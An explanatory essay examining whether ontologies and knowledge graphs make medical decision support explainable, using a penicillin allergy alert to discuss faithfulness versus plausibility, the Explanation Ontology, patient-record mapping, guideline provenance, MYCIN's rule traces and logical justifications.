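# Do ontologies and knowledge graphs make medical AI decision support explainable to clinicians and patients?

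## Clinical decision support, ontologies and the question of explanation

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or a patient advice about a particular case, such as an alert, a risk estimate or a suggested diagnosis. In 1961 Homer Warner, a cardiologist at the University of Utah, developed a mathematical model for diagnosing heart disease. SNOMED International, which maintains a large medical terminology, includes this as an early example in its guide, *Overview*. Some current systems use models that learn from data. Many others follow rules that people wrote, taking a certain action when the patient's record meets a certain condition.

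The guide gives an ordinary example of such a rule. A physician orders the antibiotic amoxicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy, and the system raises an alert. The reason fits on one line: the patient has a recorded penicillin allergy, and amoxicillin is a penicillin.

People who call ontologies and knowledge graphs a route to explainable medical AI usually have in mind something like the explanation for the allergy alert, which consists of named medical concepts and lets a reader check each step. A neural network that estimates the risk of a drug reaction offers no comparable explanation because it is a black-box model, a predictive model whose inner workings a person cannot read directly. Proponents hope that formal records of medical concepts can explain complicated systems as well as the alert is explained. Whether the records can do so depends on what they contain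 and on what "explainable" means.

### Ontologies, classifications and graphs

An ontology is a formal description of the concepts in a field and the relations between them, written so that a computer can draw conclusions from it. For example, a program that only compares words finds no match between an order for amoxicillin and a recorded allergy to penicillin. An ontology supplies the link by stating that amoxicillin is a type of penicillin.

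The central relation is subsumption. One concept subsumes another when everything that falls under the second also falls under the first. Penicillin subsumes amoxicillin because amoxicillin is a penicillin. Subsumption also holds across a chain of concepts. Bacterial pneumonia is a pneumonia, and pneumonia is an infectious disease of the lung, so a rule about lung infections covers a patient with bacterial pneumonia even if the rule's author never thought of that disease.

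"Every amoxicillin is a penicillin" is a general statement, while "This patient has a penicillin allergy" is a fact about one person. Confalonieri and Guizzardi (2023), in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, call the general statements the TBox (terminological box) and the facts about individuals the ABox (assertional box). The distinction matters in practice because different people write the two parts. An error in a general statement affects every patient it applies to, whereas an error in a patient's allergy list affects only that patient.

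The alert also needs a rule that an allergy to a substance is a reason to warn about any drug of that kind. This rule is medical knowledge that the hierarchy of concepts does not contain. According to SNOMED International's *Enabling Clinical Decision Support*, the hierarchy can be used to find the members of a drug class, but a patient may also react to a drug outside the class that has a similar structure, and nobody has settled how much similarity should trigger an alert. Reliable checking for such cross-reactions generally requires a separate source of knowledge.

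This version of the case uses the ontology SNOMED CT (Systematized Nomenclature of Medicine Clinical Terms). Filice and Kahn (2021) report in *Biomedical Ontologies to Guide AI Development in Radiology* that it has 357,533 entries and is used in more than 80 countries. Besides "is a" relations, it has attributes. For example, the concept "allergy to amoxicillin" has amoxicillin as its causative agent. Some concepts have complete logical definitions. A viral upper respiratory tract infection, for instance, is defined as an upper respiratory infection that is also a viral respiratory infection, with a virus as its cause, the upper respiratory tract as its site and an infectious process underlying it. A reasoner (a program that derives what follows logically from an ontology and a set of facts) can use such definitions to work out where a concept belongs in the hierarchy.

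The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is designed for counting, though it can look like an ontology. SNOMED International's *Using Statistical Classifications* explains that each code in a statistical classification has a single parent so that no case is counted twice. The viral infection just described would fit naturally under two parents, but a classification can place it under only one. A classification must also cover nearly every case, so it includes categories such as "not elsewhere classified", which SNOMED International's *What is the difference between a classification such as ICD-10 or ICPC* says make it exhaustive. These categories are useful for statistics and billing, but they group leftover cases rather than describe a kind of disease. Filice and Kahn state that ICD is not an ontology because it lacks relations between its terms. That is slightly too strong, since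 ICD does have a hierarchy, but the hierarchy supports few conclusions beyond which group a code belongs to.

A knowledge graph is a network of entities joined by named relations, such as a drug linked by "treats" to a disease. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Knowledge Graphs* that the definition is contested, and they adopt a similarly broad one. They also distinguish simple statements, such as "Santiago is the capital of Chile", which a single link can hold, from general statements, such as "all capitals are cities", which require adding an ontology or a set of rules to the graph. Some knowledge graphs include an ontology, which blurs the boundary between the two terms, while others are mostly links.

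PrimeKG, the Precision Medicine Knowledge Graph, is a large example of the second sort. Chandak, Huang and Zitnik (2023), in *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*, merged 20 sources into 129,375 nodes and 4,050,249 relationships. The nodes come in ten types, including 17,080 diseases, 7,957 drugs and 27,671 proteins. Some links join a drug to a disease it treats, and others join a drug to a condition in which it should not be used (a contraindication). These clinical links are a small part of the data. One source yielded 8,642 contraindications, while another yielded about 1.8 million associations between proteins and parts of the body. In one of Chandak and colleagues' examples, a program can follow links from autism to the drug risperidone through intermediate nodes. Such a path is much weaker than the deduction that amoxicillin is a penicillin, and a reader who sees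 only "explained by a medical knowledge graph" cannot tell which of the two the system provides.

### Four meanings of "explainable"

When the allergy alert appears with its one-line reason, calling the system explainable could be a claim about how the software works, how the sentence looks, what the reader understands or what the reader does next. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. The rule-based system's explanation is faithful because the software raised the alert after finding the allergy entry and finding amoxicillin under penicillin in the hierarchy. A black-box model might instead flag the order because of the patient's age and the clinic the order came from. A second program could then search the ontology for a medical reason, find the allergy, and print the same sentence. That sentence would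 still be true. It would also be plausible, meaning that it looks right to its reader, whatever produced the output. But it would not be faithful, because the model would have flagged the order even if the allergy were not in the record.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language-processing software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing plausibility from faithfulness and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all. Their example is a judge who believes that an explanation reflects how a model reached its prediction of reoffending. They also warn that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. The same applies in hospitals, so approval from a panel of doctors is evidence only of plausibility. They also think that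 perfect faithfulness is close to unattainable for complex models, and they would rather have researchers measure degrees of it.

An explanation can also be faithful and look absurd. Suppose someone preparing the hospital's drug list matched azithromycin, which is not a penicillin, to the penicillin class. This is an error in mapping, which matches entries in a patient's record to concepts in an ontology or nodes in a knowledge graph. The alert then explains that azithromycin is a penicillin. Any physician can see that this is wrong, but it is the actual reason the alert appeared, and it leads whoever maintains the system to the faulty entry, which a more plausible-sounding explanation would have hidden.

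Comprehension is what a reader can correctly state or work out after seeing an explanation, as measured by a test. A physician may find the one-line reason plausible and still be unable to say whether the same alert would appear for a different antibiotic, or whether the allergy entry records a test result or only a suspicion. A patient may accept the sentence without realising that "penicillin" names a family of drugs, and so miss that it could apply to their next prescription. Testing comprehension means asking about points like these rather than asking readers whether they found the explanation clear.

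Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A person may distrust a system and still have to use it. High agreement with the software is, by itself, weak evidence of appropriate reliance, because a physician who accepts every alert from a mostly accurate system will usually do well without showing any ability to tell good alerts from bad ones.

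SNOMED International's *Examples* gives a longer version of the allergy case, in which a physician can understand an alert without knowing whether to rely on it. A patient develops hives while taking penicillin for a sore throat, and the physician records a suspected allergy as unconfirmed. Years later, a second physician orders amoxicillin ahead of a dental procedure and gets the alert. Rather than simply obey or dismiss it, the second physician refers the patient to a specialist. The skin test is positive, and the patient receives azithromycin instead. Had the test been negative, the alert and its stated reason would have been the same, because the explanation correctly connects the warning to the allergy record but does not show whether the record is right.

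The definition is also awkward in this case. If the patient had turned out not to be allergic, a physician who withheld amoxicillin because of the alert would count as over-relying on it, although many people would call the decision prudent. Scoring reliance by whether the advice was right suits an experiment with an answer key better than it suits a warning about a risk.

The other three do not depend on faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to accept the answers that came with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights misrepresented how the system worked. Finding better decisions in a study therefore does not establish that the explanations were faithful.

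Regulators have reasons to care whether an explanation gives the actual basis for a recommendation. The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law of 2016, excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such devices. One condition, as the law firm Cooley summarises it in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software should let health professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation rather than rely primarily on the recommendation itself. On a plain reading, a sentence that a second program adds afterwards does not count as that basis. FDA researchers make a similar distinction. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring an explanation separately for its consistency under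 small changes to the input, its plausibility, its match with the model's internal mechanisms and its effect on users' performance. It measures plausibility against an expert standard, for example whether a highlighted area on a mammogram covers the lesion, which is stricter than asking whether a reader finds the explanation convincing.

### Are knowledge graphs explainable by nature?

Rajabi and Etminani (2021), in *Towards a Knowledge Graph-Based Explainable Decision Support System in Healthcare*, think knowledge graphs make medical AI decision support explainable, writing that "KGs are naturally built to be explainable." They argue that most methods for explaining AI require technical expertise, and that even a reader who follows the mathematics gains little insight into the model. They say a knowledge graph improves explanations for people without that training and gives doctors further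 evidence to consider alongside a result. In this two-page paper, they propose using graphs throughout a decision support system, from annotating medical images to warning about drug interactions.

A physician can check "amoxicillin is a penicillin" in a second, but nobody can check a table of network weights that way. However, adding a readable graph to a system does not make an unreadable model in that system any easier to read. Rajabi and Etminani also list ICD among their examples of medical knowledge graphs and ontologies, so the claim that these resources make AI explainable has to cover a billing hierarchy as well as a logical one.

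Confalonieri and Guizzardi take the opposing view, though most of their paper is about how ontologies could contribute to explainable AI by serving as reference models, supporting common-sense reasoning and helping to adjust detail to the reader. They argue that using an ontology to explain something does not make the ontology self-explanatory, and that knowledge graphs and decision trees also need explanations of their own.

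Guizzardi and Guarino (2023) make the fuller argument in *Semantics, Ontology and Explanation*. They start with a small diagram in which a relation called "treated by" links people to healthcare providers. When several providers treat one person, the diagram doesn't specify whether that is one treatment or several, or whether they happen at once or in turn, so readers fill the gap from what they already know. Guizzardi and Guarino see the same problem in AI. If a neural network were converted into a large set of if-then rules that matched it exactly, calling those rules an explanation would assume that symbolic models explain themselves, and the diagram shows that they do not always do so. They propose "ontological unpacking", an analysis of what in the world makes each statement in a model true. They acknowledge that the unpacked model is larger and more detailed than the original, so somebody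 then has to simplify it for the reader. Guizzardi, in *Data semantics, explanation and interoperability*, describes symbolic structures as only the starting point for explanation.

The disagreement is partly about readers. When readers can fill the gaps from their own knowledge, as a physician can with the word "penicillin", a bare link may be enough explanation, and the first position looks right. In other cases that knowledge helps less, because a node with a familiar name may not mean what the reader assumes. Chandak and colleagues note that clinicians have identified three subtypes of autism, while one disease ontology has 37 and the Unified Medical Language System, a US collection that connects many medical vocabularies, has 192.

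Even the allergy case has this kind of gap. In SNOMED International's story, the record carries the same concept, "allergy to penicillin", before and after the skin test. The entry was first based on an episode of hives and a physician's suspicion, and later on a positive result. An alert that shows only the concept's name reads the same in both cases, but a physician deciding whether to override it would want to know which evidence it rests on.

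## Reference models and the mapping of patient records

An allergy alert can show a physician whether the allergy entry is based on a skin test or an old suspicion only if the system was designed to record the difference. Such design decisions go into a reference model, an agreed description of the kinds of things a system handles (data, evidence, explanations) and how they relate. Confalonieri and Guizzardi give ontologies three roles in explanation: reference modelling, common-sense reasoning, and control of detail.

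Common-sense reasoning uses background knowledge that is missing from the patient's record. One way to supply it is to link medical concepts to a foundational ontology, which describes general notions such as events, parts and causes. A system that classifies an episode of hives as an event can infer that it took place over time, involved someone and manifested a disposition. In the penicillin case, the disposition would be the allergy, so the system could distinguish the patient's reaction from the condition a physician inferred from it. Most of the work that Confalonieri and Guizzardi survey under common-sense reasoning instead aims to describe black-box models in terms of ontology concepts.

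Control of detail means replacing a specific concept with a more general one, or the reverse, to suit the reader. For example, a doctor reads that a patient has an 89% chance of a heart attack, while a lay reader sees the word "high".

A reference model for explanation describes the parts of an explanation rather than any medical subject. It covers who asked, what the software recommended, how it reached that recommendation and what knowledge it used. Confalonieri and Guizzardi expect shared reference models to help developers reuse one another's components and to make AI more transparent, and so more trustworthy, to end users. It is easy to believe that they will help with reuse, but whether they make AI more transparent and trustworthy depends on what developers show people and whether it is true.

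### The Explanation Ontology

The Explanation Ontology is the reference model described at greatest length. Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation Ontology*, built it for people who design AI systems and have to choose which explanations to include. Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2023) present an expanded version under the same main title. It has 1,707 classes, or kinds of thing, but imports most of them from other ontologies and adds only 135 of its own.

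Its core classes fall into three overlapping groups. User attributes describe the person who receives the explanation: the question they ask, their situation, and characteristics such as education. System attributes describe where the output came from. An "AI method", such as an expert system, carries out an "AI task", such as deduction or ranking, to produce a "system recommendation". The recommendation concerns an "object record", which in a hospital is usually a patient, and the explanation can draw on several kinds of "knowledge". Interface attributes cover what the user enters or sees on the screen, including the question, the explanation, and the explanation's goal and preferred form.

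These fields are easy to fill in for the allergy alert. The user is the physician who orders amoxicillin, the situation is an upcoming dental procedure, and the question is "Why am I getting this warning?" The system recommendation is the alert. Deduction is the AI task, a rule-based program is the AI method, and the patient is the object record. The knowledge consists of the entry "allergy to penicillin", the ontology's statement that amoxicillin is a penicillin, and the rule that triggers a warning in such cases. The interface's goal is to help the physician decide whether to override the alert, and its form is a line of text.

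These fields don't require anyone to record how the allergy entry came about. The ontology allows an object record to have its own characteristics and knowledge, so a designer could add "suspected, never tested". If the designer doesn't think to add this, the form will still look complete.

The ontology also sorts explanations into types by the question each one answers. The first version has nine types. The 2023 version adds six (the last six rows of the table), which mostly concern how people build, test and manage the system. The table adapts Chari and colleagues' general questions to the allergy alert.

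| Type | A question about the alert | What the system needs in order to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Case-based | Which earlier patients had this alert? | A similar earlier case that had an explanation |
| Contextual | What else about this patient or visit matters? | Information beyond the explicit inputs |
| Contrastive | Why azithromycin rather than amoxicillin? | Two comparable recommendations and the facts behind each |
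| Counterfactual | What if the allergy entry were not there? | A different input and the recommendation it leads to |
| Everyday | Why does avoiding amoxicillin make sense? | An account that fits the reader's general knowledge |
| Scientific | Which studies support the warning? | Evidence from the literature |
| Simulation-based | What would happen if I followed the advice? | A working imitation of the situation |
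| Statistical | How many patients with this entry react? | Numerical evidence about outcomes |
| Trace-based | What steps led to the alert? | A record of the steps |
| Data | What data did the system use? | The dataset behind the output |
| Rationale | Why this decision, in plain terms? | A trace, or an explanation of the single output |
| Safety and performance | How did the developers check reliability? | Design plans, or the records for training and testing |
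| Impact | How will this affect me? | A statement of consequences |
| Fairness | Is the system biased against some patients? | A statement of consequences and the dataset |
| Responsibility | Whom can I ask to review this? | The name of the developer |

Chari and colleagues wrote the requirements in the right-hand column as logical definitions, so a reasoner can sort explanations into types. For example, an explanation counts as contextual if it is based on both a system recommendation and contextual knowledge about the situation or the object record.

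### From a clinician's question to the data

*Explanation Ontology in Action* (2020) gives designers a procedure for planning a system's explanations. They interview future users and list the questions those users want answered. They then match each question to a type, look up what that type requires, and plan how the system will supply it. The paper's example is a prototype for treating type 2 diabetes. A clinician asks, "What if the patient had an ASCVD risk factor?" (ASCVD is atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, in which fatty deposits narrow the arteries.) This question is counterfactual because it introduces an input that the system had not considered. Counterfactual questions require a new recommendation, so before the system can explain its answer, it has to combine the risk factor with the patient's record, consult the American Diabetes Association's guideline and select a drug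 again.

The 2020 ontology paper works through a contrastive question, "Why Drug B over Drug A?" The answer needs a "fact" that supports B (the guideline prefers it) and a "foil" that rules out A (the patient has high blood sugar, and A is not enough). The question "Why azithromycin rather than amoxicillin?" has a foil, since the allergy entry rules out amoxicillin, but no fact, because the alert never recommended azithromycin. The patient got that drug after a specialist's test, without input from the software. A designer who analyzes the question this way learns before writing any code that the alert cannot supply a full answer, which is probably the ontology's most practical use.

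The developers took the explanation types from the literature and checked them against what clinicians wanted. They held a panel with three diabetes specialists, built the prototype from what they heard, and walked clinicians through a complex case. In the 2020 paper, Chari and colleagues report that clinicians needed everyday and contextual explanations more than half the time. Seneviratne, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Semantically enabling clinical decision support recommendations*, describe what appears to be the same study, but name contrastive, counterfactual and contextual explanations as the ones clinicians used or needed most. In both accounts clinicians want several types, but the ranking looks too unstable to rely on.

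### What the tests of the ontology covered

A reasoner that sorts explanations depends on the links a designer has entered and cannot check them. In one demonstration in the 2023 paper, a user asks why they should eat the spiced cauliflower soup that a recipe program recommended, and the answer is that cauliflower is in season. Chari and colleagues say that an ordinary question-answering program does not look for seasonal information. The designer links the explanation to the season, and the reasoner then classes it as contextual. The season is a good reason to eat the soup, but nothing indicates that the program recommended the soup for that reason.

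The ontology's plain-language description of a contextual explanation refers to information "that affected the computation", but its logical definition omits that condition. The definition would therefore accept the unfaithful allergy explanation, in which a black-box model flags an order because of the patient's age and a second program finds the allergy afterwards. The second program's explanation is based on a recommendation and on knowledge about the patient, which is all the definition requires. A trace-based explanation is safer because it needs a record of the system's steps, though someone still has to check that the record is genuine.

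The 2023 evaluation covers five use cases: recipe recommendation, employee retention, a health survey, medical spending and credit approval. Three concern food or health, but none gives a clinician advice about a patient. The definitions can also fit loosely. In the health survey case, the reasoner classed an explanation about which questionnaire was most representative as contextual, because a questionnaire that patients answer counts as part of their environment.

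Chari and colleagues also used competency questions, a standard test in which developers list questions the ontology should answer and write database queries to check that it does. One question is which AI models can generate a trace-based explanation, and the query returns knowledge-based systems and decision trees. The same people wrote the questions and the ontology, so a correct answer shows that they put the information in and can retrieve it. For an outside view, they consulted two system designers, both from their own laboratory, who suggested clearer wording for some of the questions. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* names system developers as the target users, so it is reasonable that the tests did not include patients. However, nobody has tested whether designers elsewhere choose better explanations with the ontology,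 or whether readers understand those explanations better.

*MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025), a later system, uses the ontology while it is running. A language model turns a user's question into a structured form and assigns it an explanation type. The program then looks up in the ontology which explanation methods suit that type and runs them on a model that predicts diabetes. Another language model writes up the results. For example, when a user asks why a 60-year-old woman with a BMI of 28 has a raised risk of diabetes, the system classifies the question as contrastive and runs a method that scores how much each input contributed to the prediction.

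The ontology's role here is the choice of explanation type and method, and a suitable type did not guarantee a good explanation. Chari and colleagues describe the explanations as accurate and close to the results they were supposed to summarise, but the text's faithfulness to those results was only 25% over 170 explanations. In their worked example, the question concerns a 55-year-old man with a BMI of 18, and they present the resulting rules as the reason the model predicted diabetes. Under one of those rules, however, a BMI of 32.25 or less means no diabetes. The example also uses a male patient, although the dataset contains only women.

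Twenty students and researchers who work with AI rated the system, and no clinicians or patients took part. Only a third answered neutrally or better when asked whether they felt confident in it, and the same share when asked whether they liked using it for decisions.

### Patient records as a graph

Every type of explanation needs content, and in a hospital much of that content comes from patient records. Two widely used standards describe how to organise these records. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) defines units such as "Patient" and "Condition" that hospitals can exchange. The OMOP Common Data Model (from the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership) defines a common set of database tables for research. A diagnosis cited in an explanation has to come from a structure like these, although neither standard provides explanations itself.

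*FHIR-Ontop-OMOP* (Xiao, Pfaff and colleagues, 2022) describes software that presents an OMOP database as a knowledge graph in the FHIR format. A developer specifies how each column corresponds to part of the graph. For instance, a row in the "Person" table becomes a Patient node, and the date in one of its columns becomes that patient's birth date. The data stay in the tables. The software translates each query of the graph into one that the database can run and returns the answer in graph form. The graph for MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care patients, had 46,520 patients, 716,595 conditions and about 365 million observations.

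FHIR records diagnoses in a structure called CodeableConcept, which can hold a code from an ontology, some text, or both. In Xiao and colleagues' example, a condition may have the SNOMED CT code for a burnt ear or only the words "Burnt Ear". A physician understands either, but a reasoner can use only the code, because the words alone do not connect the ear to the rest of the ontology's hierarchy.

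Xiao and colleagues describe such graphs as a foundation for explainable AI. To test whether the conversion preserved the data, they ran five queries on the original database and five equivalent ones on the graph, and the patient counts were identical. They call this "faithfulness", but the term here refers to the copying of data, not to how a model reached its output. Identical counts are weaker evidence than identical lists of patients. In a second test, graph data for 100 patients conformed fully to the FHIR format, which they say was unsurprising because their template follows the format's structure.

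The software covers eleven kinds of FHIR record, but not FHIR's separate record for allergies. A penicillin allergy would appear in this graph only if the hospital had stored it as something else, such as a condition. Otherwise, an explanation built on the graph would omit the allergy, even if every count were correct.

### Where a recommendation comes from

Even when the allergy entry is present and the alert appears, the physician may want to know who decided that it should appear, and on what evidence. Most decision support rules start as sentences in a clinical guideline, and the sources and strength of evidence often get lost when programmers turn those sentences into code. In the *Journal of Biomedical Semantics*, Seneviratne and colleagues describe the Guideline Provenance Ontology (G-Prov), which they built to keep this information attached to the rules. They designed it around three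 questions a clinician might ask about a treatment suggestion: where it comes from, which publications support it and how recent it is.

G-Prov links a rule to a guideline recommendation, and the recommendation to its evidence grade, the sentences that justify it and the publications those sentences cite. Seneviratne and colleagues applied it to an existing ontology for treating type 2 diabetes, whose rules had no sources. They extracted two chapters of the American Diabetes Association's guideline with a script, then searched by hand for a recommendation that fitted each rule. A medical expert checked the result. In the prototype, a clinician who gets a suggestion can see the recommendation behind it, the supporting literature and the date.

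Adding sources after the rules are written can misstate where a rule came from. The people who wrote the diabetes rules used Canadian and European guidelines as well as the American one, so a rule that agrees with an American recommendation may have come from somewhere else. G-Prov nevertheless records the link with a relation called "was derived from". This hardly matters to a clinician who wants to know whether good evidence supports the advice, but it does matter to a maintainer who needs to find every rule that a change in the Canadian guideline affects.

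A companion ontology describes the patients in the studies that a guideline cites. Seneviratne and colleagues modelled 41 such publications and could then plot a patient against a study's participants on age, blood pressure and other measures. One of their example patients was younger than anyone in the study, so a clinician could see that the results might not apply to that patient. About half of the publications they analysed included adults over 70. A physician could use such information to decide whether to follow a recommendation, and a rule trace would never contain it. They developed the prototype with a clinical expert who co-authored the paper, and they acknowledge that it still needs testing with users in real settings.

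### Matching diagnosis codes to a knowledge graph

A patient's record and a knowledge graph usually come from different people who use different terms. To link a patient's diagnosis to the graph, software needs a mapping that shows which node the diagnosis corresponds to. Confalonieri and Guizzardi consider this alignment one of the main difficulties for ontology-based explanation. They say that it requires human supervision and manual adjustment, and that no blueprint exists for it.

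Wang, Vinh and colleagues (2025) automated the work in *Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction*. To train a model that predicts diseases at a patient's next hospital visit, they matched 7,423 diagnosis codes from MIMIC-III to nodes in PrimeKG, the large medical graph described earlier. The codes were all from ICD-9, an older edition of the International Classification of Diseases.

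The procedure has three stages. In the first, the program looks for a node whose name is exactly the same as the text of the code. If there is none, it goes on to compare meanings. An embedding model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The program measures this with cosine similarity, which for two vectors *u* and *v* is

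cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

and which equals 1 when they point the same way. The program provisionally accepts the closest node if the similarity is above 0.85. In the last stage GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, receives every provisional match and confirms, corrects or rejects it on medical grounds.

For a code with the text "personal history of allergy to penicillin", a graph of diseases and drugs may well have no node with exactly that name. The closest node might be "penicillin allergy" or the drug "penicillin". All three are worded similarly, and a similarity score does not distinguish a patient who reacts to a substance from the substance itself. The threshold of 0.85 excludes distant matches, but it cannot exclude close matches with a different meaning. GPT-4o has to exclude those, and Wang and colleagues describe no separate check by a person.

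Wang and colleagues ended up with 1,513 mapped nodes for the diagnosis codes, about a fifth of the number of codes they started with. Several codes can map to the same node, so this does not mean that four-fifths of the codes had no match. Of the 25 diseases to be predicted, only 10 mapped cleanly, among them pneumonia, essential hypertension and chronic kidney disease, and they restricted their evaluation to those. Their results therefore apply to the diseases that fit the graph. The other 15 presumably included some broad groupings, since the list came from a scheme that combines codes into categories, and a category such as "other diseases of the liver" has no single counterpart in a graph of specific diseases.

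When coverage is incomplete, an explanation can leave out a code that influenced the prediction, and readers cannot see the omission. The predictive model receives all of a patient's codes, but a path through the graph can start only from a mapped one, so the explanation includes only what the graph contains.

### How errors reach the explanation

Wang and colleagues report how many nodes they matched, but not how many of the matches were right. They acknowledge that gaps and biases in PrimeKG can pass into the explanations. Wang and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Seneviratne and colleagues did not measure how often two coders would give the same patient the same code, or how often a statement in an ontology is wrong or out of date. Even low error rates would add up, because an explanation is right only if every link in it is right. If, for illustration, the code, the match and the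 ontology's statement were each right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all three would be right in about 86% of cases (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), and about one explanation in seven would contain an error.

Any physician will notice some of these errors, such as an alert that lists azithromycin as a penicillin. But suppose a patient tells a nurse that her mother is allergic to penicillin, and somebody enters the code for "allergy to penicillin" in the patient's own record. If a physician then prescribes amoxicillin, the explanation in the alert will be that the patient has a penicillin allergy and amoxicillin is a penicillin. This explanation is faithful, since the software did use that entry, but it is wrong, and nothing in it would lead the physician to suspect so. The physician could discover the error only by asking the patient or checking the original note.

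Outdated knowledge is just as hard to spot. Seneviratne and colleagues converted two editions of the American rules for staging breast cancer into ontologies. The seventh edition uses the size of the tumour, the number of affected lymph nodes and whether the cancer has spread. The eighth adds the tumour's grade and biomarkers such as oestrogen receptor status. They extracted 19 criteria from the seventh edition and 407 from the eighth, and the same patient can have a different stage under each. A system that still used the seventh edition would explain its result with correct facts about the tumour and correct logic, but the stage and any treatment options the ontology attaches to it could be out of date. The researchers' software lets a clinician switch between editions and see whether the stage goes up, goes down or stays the same.

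Ontology content can also be wrong from the start. Confalonieri and Guizzardi illustrate control of detail with a small heart disease ontology that defines high blood pressure as the combination of asymptomatic chest pain and an upsloping segment on a heart tracing. They meant it as a toy example, and no cardiologist would accept the definition, because high blood pressure is found by measuring blood pressure. But their simplified explanation for lay readers replaces the two findings with "high blood pressure", so a patient would read that a condition nobody had measured was raising their risk of a heart attack. Only the doctor's version keeps the original findings, which give the doctor a chance to object.

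Designers can make such errors easier to find by keeping the intermediate steps. CodeableConcept can already store the original words next to the code, so an alert could show "mother allergic to penicillin" beside the concept somebody chose for it. A system could also store which stage of the mapping produced a match, the similarity score, and the edition of the guideline or ontology in use. Few physicians would want to see all of this with every alert, but a physician who doubted an alert could look up these details.

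## How a reasoner shows why a conclusion follows

When a physician doubts an alert, the system has to pick out the few details that led to it and show how they produced it. MYCIN, a program developed by Stanford University researchers in the 1970s, could already do this. It asked a physician questions about a patient with a serious infection, worked out which bacteria were the likely cause and recommended drugs. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules that the researchers had obtained from experts.

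### MYCIN's rule traces

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that could help establish its identity and checked their conditions. If a condition was unknown, MYCIN made it a new goal and either tried further rules or asked the physician. It stored each goal, the rules it tried and whether each rule succeeded. Such a record, called a rule trace, shows which rules fired on which facts to produce an output.

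Physicians could consult the trace with two commands, WHY and HOW. In a sample dialogue in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program prints the rule it is working on. It has already established that the organism is a gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. A second WHY shows the next goal up, which is to use the family to identify the organism. HOW shows the evidence behind a conclusion. When the physician asks how the program knows that the organism is gram-negative, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question the physician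 had answered.

That reply separates what MYCIN inferred from what somebody typed in, which the one-line reason in an allergy alert does not do.

A rule trace is faithful because the program reads it from the record it kept while working. Scott and colleagues thought that printing the rules could be enough to explain an action if the rules adequately showed why the program took it, but MYCIN's rules often did not.

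### What the rules left out

A program called GUIDON used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey recalls his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations could do for a student. One rule was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." A trace can show that this rule fired because the patient is six, but it can't give the reason for the rule, which is that tetracycline builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Nobody had put that reason into the program, which reached the right answer without it.

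The omission matters when following the rule would be a mistake. Clancey points out that the infection might kill a child whom tetracycline would only disfigure, and that a physician who knows the reason for the rule can weigh these harms and decide to break it. The allergy alert's rule similarly omits what the drug might do to an allergic patient, and a mild rash calls for a different decision than a fatal reaction.

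MYCIN's rules also left out the strategy behind the order of its questions. One rule about meningitis checks first whether the patient is over 17 and then whether the patient is alcoholic. Whoever wrote it put age first so that the program would not ask about a child's drinking, but MYCIN treated the two as ordinary conditions and could not explain their order. Sometimes the order had no strategy behind it, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in the order in which people had entered them. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule had a lower number.

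Clancey proposed recording the missing knowledge separately: the causes that support a rule, the categories that organise diseases and findings, and the strategy for using them. He saw that causal explanation has no natural end. Explaining the tetracycline rule soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds, but most readers are satisfied well before that, once the explanation connects with something they already know. He also found that physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, so a few extra questions would not have filled the gaps.

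Ten years later, Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, no longer saw the support for a rule as objective documentation of its correctness. People can give many reasons for and against the same rule as circumstances change, so he preferred to record what had been wrong with the previous version. This correction is fair, but it doesn't undermine his earlier finding that a trace can report exactly what a program did and still omit why its authors made it do so.

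### Entailment and justification

Logic fixes the meaning of the statements an ontology reasoner works with, so what counts as a reason for a conclusion can be defined precisely. An ontology *O* entails a conclusion *η*, written *O* ⊨ *η*, if *η* is true in every situation where all the statements in *O* are true. Entailment therefore guarantees a true conclusion only when the statements in *O* are true.

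A justification is a smallest set of statements in the ontology from which a given conclusion follows. Horridge, Parsia and Sattler, in *Computing Explanations for Entailments in Description Logic Based Ontologies*, define it by three conditions. A set *J* is a justification for *η* if

- *J* ⊆ *O* (every statement in *J* comes from the ontology),
- *J* ⊨ *η* (the conclusion follows from *J* alone), and
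- no proper subset of *J* entails *η* (every statement in *J* is necessary).

"Smallest" here means that the conclusion would not follow without every statement in the set. Another justification for the same conclusion may have fewer statements.

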